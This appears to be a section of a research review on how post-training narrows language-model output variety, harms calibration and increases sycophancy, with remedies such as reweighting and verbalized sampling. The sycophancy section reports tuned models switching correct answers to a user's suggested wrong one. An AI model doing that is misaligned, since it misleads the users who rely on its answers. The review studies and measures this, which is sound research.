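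Another reason these shares are approximate is that the comparison before and after training covers somewhat different prompts. A prompt counts toward C only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct, and the base model meets that condition on fewer prompts, probably the easier ones.

The loss of variety makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common, which is one way to improve a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% because the most common answer was often the misconception. Sixteen matching answers from a narrow model are therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

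Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They conclude that this doesn't restore variety, and that the narrowing therefore lies in the weights, not the format. Their scores support this on most tasks but not on summaries. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning doubled its variety from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so some of the added variety may have been errors.

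The study is also limited to 7-billion-parameter models and, in all its main results, to a temperature of 0.6. The researchers tested the base model at its recommended settings and found that the study's settings had lowered its variety by 11%. That is small compared with a 62% loss, but they didn't repeat the check on the finished models.

The study also does not isolate the effect of the safety data. RL-Zero was trained without the supervised and preference stages, which contain the safety examples, and it kept most of the variety in its answers. But those stages also contain millions of examples unrelated to safety.

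### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that gives a narrow range of answers may have lost the less common ones, or it may still have the information and fail to use it. To find out which, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

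Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions for drawing a random number, gave average total variation distances from the target of between 0.43 and 0.52 across five tasks. Asking for a list of examples or a set of probabilities reduced the distance to 0.03. The instruction clearly affected the model's output, because swapping the two percentages made it answer B. The same problem occurred when GPT-4o was asked for a random number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

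Sampling from a distribution is harder than describing it because each call is independent. To produce A in 70% of calls, the model has to give A a probability of 70% on each call, whereas to describe the distribution it only has to write two numbers. Describing is especially easy when the prompt already states the percentages, so the description test then provides little evidence of what the model has learned.

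Post-training made the problem worse in all three model families that Jang and colleagues tested, including Mistral, whose developer used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. On one 70/30 target, the tuned Llama model did better than its base version.

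*CogGym* (2026) provides a harder test of what a model knows, because the target is the distribution of people's answers in psychological experiments. In the vast majority of the experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate of the human distribution was closer to the actual one than ten repeated answers from the model were.

### Simulated survey respondents

This gap matters because researchers and marketers increasingly replace survey respondents with a language model. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and ask how she would answer. Repeating this with many descriptions, or personas, produces a simulated poll.

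Jang and colleagues ran such a poll with GPT-4o, using 100 questions from the Pew Research Center and 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The total variation distance from the real Pew results was 0.46. When they instead asked the model once per question to estimate how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22. They also put some questions to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of these cases, all 50 answers were identical.

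Such consistency would be realistic for one person but not for a persona, because its six traits describe thousands of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size support a policy. A model that always gives each group's majority answer will produce support of 100% and 0%. The overall figure of 50% is still correct, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. If 60% of each group supports the policy, the simulated poll will show 100% support.

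Personas taken from actual Pew respondents still gave a distance of 0.48, so poorly chosen personas don't explain the error. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, because even on the 25 questions where the model's estimates were worst, they were closer to the Pew results than the simulated poll was (0.34 compared with 0.49). The estimates were also more accurate in a smaller test on three open models. However, the models' pretraining data may have included published Pew results. As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check such an estimate for a population without survey data.

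A model can predict individuals' behavior well and still give responses that vary less than people's do. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth at predicting what individual people would do, but ninth and eleventh at matching the distribution of responses. Leading general-purpose models reproduced between 53% and 70% of the standard deviation in people's responses, compared with 93% for Centaur-70B, a model built to predict human behavior. Predicting individuals accurately can conflict with matching the distribution, as in the earlier example of guessing the gender of nurses.

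Simulated respondents can also be wrong in ways that narrowing doesn't explain. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the profiles of 9,249 people from a 2012 US survey and asked which of 17 kinds of music each person liked. They collected 554,940 simulated responses. The table shows the percentage who liked each of six genres.

| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
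|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Country | 44% | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 76% | 89% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Latin | 18% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 11% | 14% |

Almost half of the real respondents didn't say they liked classic rock, but in the simulated samples that group shrank to between 1% and 5%. This looks like the loss of a minority answer. However, a model that gave each group's most common answer should have made gospel less popular in most groups, and the share of respondents who liked it roughly tripled instead. The models seem biased toward answering that people like things, and narrowing then makes those answers nearly unanimous.

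The links between tastes were also wrong in the simulated data. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre was linked to liking another, for all 136 pairs of genres. The strengths in the simulated and real data had a correlation of only 0.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among people and 0.61 in the simulated data. The average strength was almost the same in both datasets, at 0.25 and 0.26, so comparing the averages alone would not have revealed the problem. Some of the simulated links may come from pooling three models with different tendencies. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether post-training caused any of these errors.

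### Repeated names in fiction

Fiction offers a simple way to measure narrowing, because a program can count characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include the same kind of material, usually five pictures or a list of the things they showed. The main measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

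Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where c_i is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of named characters. Without special instructions, the average was 7.3%. That is about what a writer would produce by drawing at random from 14 equally common names. A model's favorite name, often Elara or Elias, typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters.

A heroine called Elara is unobjectionable in a single story, so a narrow range of names becomes visible only across many stories. The study compared the stories' names with official registers. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the top five in the register. A large sample of human fiction would be a fairer comparison, because novelists don't choose names in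 proportion to births either, but using one seems unlikely to close a gap of that size.

Asking the models to avoid clichéd names made no clear difference. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced the most common name's share to 8%, but other names replaced them, much as 37 replaced 42. Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also cut the share of English characters with a registered first name from 52% to 20%, because the models started inventing names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a program that counts names across stories. The model proposes several sets of names, and the program rejects those that have already appeared too often. This lowered the chance of a match to 0.4%, so the models were able to produce other names.

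The study doesn't compare models before and after post-training, but it cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This is unusually direct evidence that post-training examples can lead a model to repeat a particular story, although it has no evident connection to safety.

### Models that vary more than people

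Post-trained models do not always give a narrower range of answers than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared two Gemma and two Qwen models with human data. On survey questions, three of the four models repeated answers more often than people did. On programming tasks, the Gemma models' programs were more alike than human ones, but the Qwen models' programs were more varied. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the words that people and models used about travel destinations and found that people's answers were only about average in how much they repeated the same words.

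These findings are compatible with the Olmo 3 results because Karouzos and colleagues compared finished models with their base model, not with people. If a base model varies more than people do, post-training can remove much of that variety and still leave the model more varied than people.

Greater variety isn't necessarily an advantage. The human programs in the comparison had all been accepted as correct solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that didn't work.

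## Evidence on confidence and agreement with the user

A model that gives the same answer sixteen times can look certain even when the answer is wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For questions with known answers, this standard is harder to dispute than the standards for stories or political opinions.

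A related fault is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Post-training often makes a model's confidence less reliable. It may also make the model easier to sway, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret.

### How to calculate calibration error

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

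ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The table works through an invented test of 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
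| All | 100 | 0.81 | 0.70 | – | 0.130 |

The error is 0.13, where 0 is perfect. The model was slightly underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the other two, but the total error doesn't show this.

A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores help identify wrong answers. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has an error of zero, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

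The error can also fall without any change in confidence. If a model is always 99% confident and its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the error drops from 0.29 to 0.14.

The result also depends on what counts as confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model gives to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behavior such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Most users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities help them only if the wording reflects those probabilities.

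### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. The pretrained model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained model's were less so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any.

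Outside researchers have therefore studied open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template. The table shows the calibration error of the token probabilities for all four options, not just the chosen one.

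| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The error rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.22 on average, although accuracy also improved. About five-sixths of the increase was present without the template, so most of it comes from the weights.

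Confidence stated in words followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the template. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately and the percentages didn't have to add up to 100.

In the same study, tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Each model saw the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher on average for the model's "own" answer, and the gap was 27 points when the model chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. The wording differed slightly between the two versions ("your answer" and "the answer"),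 which could account for part of the effect.

This suggests a fix that requires no retraining. An auditor can use an ordinary chat interface to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Average confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked, compared with 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

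### Why a right-or-wrong reward favors certainty

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied models trained with this reward. A correct "yes" earns 1 and a wrong "yes" earns 0 whether the model gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%, so the reward does not penalize a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

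Over many sampled answers, this reward favors certainty, just as always guessing "woman" gave the most correct answers in the earlier example about nurses. If "yes" is correct for 60% of a set of questions the model can't tell apart, training pushes the model toward answering "yes" every time with complete certainty, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Training a model to predict text has a different effect. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the penalty for these questions averages

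−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This penalty is smallest at p = 0.6, the calibrated value. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this argument to explain why base models are often well calibrated. If a model's 70%-confident answers were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty, so it should harm calibration less than preference training does. In one line of models based on Mistral 7B, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

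Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. They used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, the calibration error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 60%.

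A second measure, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's definition, this partial error can't be larger than the full error, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples. On commonsense questions, Qwen3-8B's error fell from 0.168 to 0.060 with supervised training, but only to 0.148 with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with supervised training and to 83.8% with GRPO. Some of this difference may come from the format, because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering.

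When a model's reasoning ends in "yes", the next token is almost certain to be "yes", so that token's probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the reasoning. To see whether different reasoning would give better-calibrated probabilities, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. They concluded that the models produced no calibrated answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

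### When base models are badly calibrated

Base models are not always well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even on mathematics, but they were badly calibrated on both mathematics datasets when they reasoned step by step.

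The base models were underconfident in these cases. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples for every question, its confidence is 60% but the accuracy of its most common answer is 100%. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set. Post-training therefore doesn't always replace good calibration with overconfidence.

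Ma and colleagues report errors above 0.3 on competition mathematics for "base" models. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems, because the "base" models in their main comparisons, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been post-trained.

### Repairs to calibration

More supervised training can greatly reduce the error. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, started with Qwen3-4B, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning. They trained three versions on the same data, which included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

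| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that supervised training restored the model's calibration, but they didn't test the base model, so the original level is unknown. The training data also covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, so the error of 0.034 may not carry over to new tasks. Yaldiz and colleagues provide some evidence that the benefit can carry over. After supervised training on one moderation dataset, Qwen3-8B's error on a different one fell from 0.155 to 0.068.

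Better calibration also made the confidence scores more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the system searched, from 25% of questions to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised version, the rate rose from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system is.

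Another repair, by Ma and colleagues, has the model state its confidence after each answer and rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The answer is still scored as right or wrong. The stated confidence earns more the closer it is to the average of two numbers, the score for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. The error of the stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. An earlier method that combined both aims in one reward reached an error of 0.139 but an accuracy of only 56.5%.

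A third approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence scores afterward. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small pretrained model to guide the correction, without needing the correct answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. This is useful to an auditor who has no access to the base version of a closed model, but it doesn't change the wording users see.

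### Answers that follow a cue in the prompt

A model may also change a correct answer because of something irrelevant in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested base and tuned models from five families with seven kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion that a wrong answer is correct
- an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer
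- a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong answer
- worked examples with wrong answers
- two kinds of worked examples with a misleading pattern
- an invented earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen a wrong answer

Only the first is sycophancy in the usual sense. The models answered each multiple-choice question with a single letter, once with the cue and once without. Base and tuned versions received identical prompts. A pair counts as flipped if the model was right without the cue and chose the suggested wrong answer with it, and as resisted if the model was right both times.

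Four of the five base models flipped on 0.2% to 3.9% as many pairs as their tuned versions, but the base models also had far fewer usable pairs. The table instead shows flipped pairs as a share of all flipped and resisted pairs, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Family | Base, all cues | Tuned, all cues | Tuned, user's suggestion | Tuned, invented earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 46.9% | 33.8% | 72.9% |
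| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 31.7% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 49.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 64.7% | 43.4% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 23.6% | 13.2% | 27.7% |

The gap remains large in the first four families, though smaller than the counts suggest. Mistral's base version, for example, flipped at about 13% of the tuned version's rate, not 1.7%. In all five tuned models, an answer that seemed to be the model's own caused more flips than one suggested by the user. This fits the finding that models are more confident in their own answers.

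### Robust, or not following the prompt

A low flip rate can mean that a model resists misleading cues or that it isn't using the prompt. For example, a model that always answered A would have a flip rate of zero. The rate only includes questions the model got right without the cue, which for this model are the ones where A is correct, and it would still answer A after the cue was added.

On one set of worked examples, four base models from different developers each had 0 flipped and 81 resisted pairs. The simplest explanation is that they all kept choosing the same letter. With the irrelevant arguments, OLMo 2's base version had no usable pairs. Gupta and colleagues explain that base models rarely gave a readable answer to those prompts.

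In the cue study, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had only a quarter as many usable pairs as the tuned version (3,173 against 12,686), probably because the prompts suited it badly. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the shortage. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which gave base models a plain prompt, the base version answered 63% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 69% for the tuned version.

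Qwen is the exception, but its results may have the same explanation. Its base version flipped on more than half of its 10,248 usable pairs, far more pairs than the other base models had, and post-training cut the rate to 23.6%. Qwen's developer had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base version may already have learned to follow such prompts. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but couldn't test it. If so, learning to use the prompt may be what exposes a model to misleading cues, and later training can reduce the problem.

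Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cues' effects inside the models. For each cue, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on resisted pairs from those on flipped pairs. They then tested whether position along this direction distinguished flipped from resisted pairs in a dataset they had not used to compute it. In the tuned models, the average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82. Removing the direction while the model answered corrected 7% to 20% of the flips, compared with less than 5% for a random direction, so the direction affects the answers.

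Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the researchers tested whether base activations could predict which pairs the tuned version would flip on. Because the tuned version might flip on harder questions, they also ran the test on prompts without the cue and compared the results. Excluding Qwen, the cue raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. They contrast this with the tuned models, which scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, but that figure is not corrected for question difficulty. A base model that handled the prompt badly would also produce a weak signal.

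In the base models, the user's suggestion gave the clearest signal, raising the AUROC by 0.17. This suggests that base models register a user's opinion even though they rarely follow it in this test.

Across OLMo 2's checkpoints, the flip rate on questions the model answered correctly without a cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the rise therefore came before training on human preferences, which many researchers link to sycophancy. Models also learn to answer in the requested format during supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation either.

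It would help settle the question to repeat the test with plain prompts that base models can answer, and to report how often each model chose each letter. An auditor who only wants to know whether a finished model is easily swayed doesn't need a base model, and can ask the finished model the same questions with and without a misleading hint. Those questions should allow full answers, because Gupta and colleagues tested only single-letter answers, and a small trial in which the models reasoned before answering gave quite different internal directions.

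## Correcting a distortion that has been measured

An auditor or developer who has measured a distortion can try to correct it in the outputs, in the prompt or in the training. Anyone who can use a model can adjust its outputs, but usually only the developer can change its training. Some remedies move the model toward a chosen distribution, such as an even split, while others restore the base model's variety, along with any biases it had.

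### Reweighting the outputs

Suppose the standard for the nurse stories is an even split, and a model makes the nurse a woman in 941 of 1,000 stories and a man in 59. Reweighting leaves the stories as they are but counts some of them more than others. The weight of each story is

w = target share / model's share

A story about a woman therefore gets a weight of 0.500 / 0.941, or about 0.53, and a story about a man gets a weight of 0.500 / 0.059, or about 8.5. Each group then has a total weight of 500.

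The method corrects statistics calculated from the stories. Suppose the nurse overrules a doctor in 30% of the stories about women and 50% of those about men. The plain average is 31% because most of the stories are about women. The weighted average is 40%, the same as it would be in a set with equal numbers of stories about women and men.

The correction costs precision, because 59 stories now carry half the total weight. Kish, whose design effect measures the cost of repeated templates, also has a formula for the effective sample size, which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

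n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 4,503, so the 1,000 stories carry as much information as about 222 equally weighted ones. The worst-case margin of error grows from 3.1 to 6.6 percentage points. Discarding all but 59 of the stories about women would also balance the set, but leave only 118 stories.

Correcting the distortion takes many more samples when the answer is rarer. If only 1% of the stories were about men, the same 1,000 stories would have an effective sample size of about 40, and at 0.1% it would be 4. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a general result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the model.

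Reweighting can't restore an answer that the model never gives, because there are no samples of it to weight. A very rare answer causes the same problem in practice. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of using draws from a normal distribution to study values at least five standard deviations above the mean. Only about three draws in ten million land there, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

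### Selecting outputs to match the target

A publisher needs the stories themselves to be balanced, so correcting statistics about them isn't enough. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get balanced stories through a model's ordinary interface. A program first makes a list of target attributes, for example by tossing a coin for each story. It then calls the model repeatedly until it has an output for every item on the list. The paper proves that the selected outputs follow the target distribution exactly, provided the model produces every required attribute at least occasionally. The method doesn't require knowing how often the model produces each attribute.

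With the model above, a single story would take 9 calls on average, and a set of 100 would take about 850. If the model wrote about a male nurse only once in 1,000 stories, each story in a balanced set would take about 500 calls. To limit the number of calls, a second version of the method stops earlier and lets the result differ from the target by a chosen amount.

The method brought the outputs of three image generators and the personas written by GPT-5.5 closer to their targets. It also helped when the prompt asked for a specific demographic group, because the generators did not always follow that instruction.

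By design, the selection leaves everything else about the outputs unchanged. If the model portrays male nurses as heroic more often than female nurses, the same will be true in the balanced set. The result also depends on how accurately the classifier labels each output, since a wrong label puts a story in the wrong group.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest change to a prompt is to state the target, but this often fails. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Qwen and Llama chat models with prompts about 39 occupations. They measured how far the shares of each gender, race or sentiment were from their targets. Stating the target percentages increased the average error in all four models.

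Raising the temperature isn't a practical substitute. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split could require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting for the model they used is 2.

A more direct approach is to make the random choice outside the model. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a request for a picture of a doctor into separate prompts for different groups, in the target proportions. For the nurse stories, software could choose a woman or a man at random, with equal probability, and specify that choice in the prompt. Each story would take one call instead of nine, but the method corrects only the attributes someone has listed, and it fails when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

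Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the Pew survey results from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise. Asking the model once for the whole distribution was still more accurate, with a distance of 0.22.

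### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a technique called verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Their prompt asks for five responses drawn at random from the full distribution. The software can use all five, or pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

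In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did, measured with embeddings. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities. Asking for a list accounted for almost all the improvement in diversity for jokes, while adding the probabilities accounted for most of it for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that on simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8%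 of the possible ones and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%. The probabilities probably didn't cause this gap, because the plain request covered only 76.3% when it was placed in the system prompt, where the verbalized prompt also was.

Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the diversity that post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. After preference training, ordinary prompts retained 23.8% of the base model's diversity and verbalized sampling retained 66.8%. The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large in bigger models as in smaller ones. The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality somewhat, more so in smaller models.

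The method also doesn't determine which distribution a model's outputs should match. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a public collection of pretraining text. That is a good result if the aim is to recover what the model learned in pretraining. But if that text mostly describes nurses as women, recovering its distribution would also restore the stereotype.

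An operator can control repetition across many requests by adding a record of past outputs, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues did with a program that counts names. Verbalized sampling of the names alone reduced matches by an average of 89%, and adding the record increased the reduction to 95%. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

### Training toward a chosen target

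A developer can train the model on examples in the desired proportions. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues compared several ways to do this. Their own method adds a special token for each attribute value, such as "male" or "female". One part of the training sets the probabilities of these tokens to the target shares, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the chosen token. The table shows the average error over six tests, in which the target was either real-world statistics or an even split.

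| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| DPO | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Special tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The special tokens gave the lowest average error in every model, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Real-world targets were harder to match than even splits. For US gender statistics, the special tokens barely reduced the smaller Qwen model's error, from 0.159 without any correction to 0.158.

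DPO increased the average error in all four models. When the target was an even gender split, its error was 0.500 in every case, which means the models wrote about only one gender in each occupation. Men and women appeared equally often in the preferred answers, so the formula for preference training predicts no shift toward either. The collapse resembles the experiment with 1s and 2s, where training also converged on one of two equally rewarded answers.

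Other changes to preference training serve different purposes. Nash learning, for example, protects average user satisfaction but does not move the outputs toward a chosen distribution.

### Preserving the variety of pretraining

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) instead try to prevent narrowing during training. They first compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labeled features such as genre, location and the main character's name. The researchers used the entropy of these labels to measure variety.

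Story variety increased with model size in base models but generally decreased with size in post-trained models. Asking the post-trained models for several stories at once increased variety, though not to the level of the base models. In Llama, it kept variety roughly constant as size increased.

The proposed explanation is that post-training changes two things together: what a model writes about and how it writes. Let z be a short description of the content, such as a topic and a location. The aim is to produce an answer y to a prompt x with probability

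P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where R is the distribution of content learned in pretraining and Q is the way of answering learned in post-training.

One language model tags the pretraining text by topic, location, people and similar features, and a second model learns to write these tags before each passage. The post-training examples also have tags, but the developer leaves those tags out of the training objective, so the second model learns to answer in the new style without learning the examples' narrower choice of content. When a user sends a prompt, this model first writes tags at random and then writes an answer that fits them.

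Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way, using the supervised data from Tülu 3. The table shows the entropy of the models' stories, where higher means more varied. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Version | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
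| With tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| With tags in training, but not when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the gap closed by tags | 73% | 56% | 85% |

With the tags, the largest model lost only about a sixth as much variety as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. It was only slightly less accurate, averaging 62.3% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Variety declines with size more clearly in the released Qwen and Llama models than in these three models, where it hardly changed after ordinary fine-tuning.

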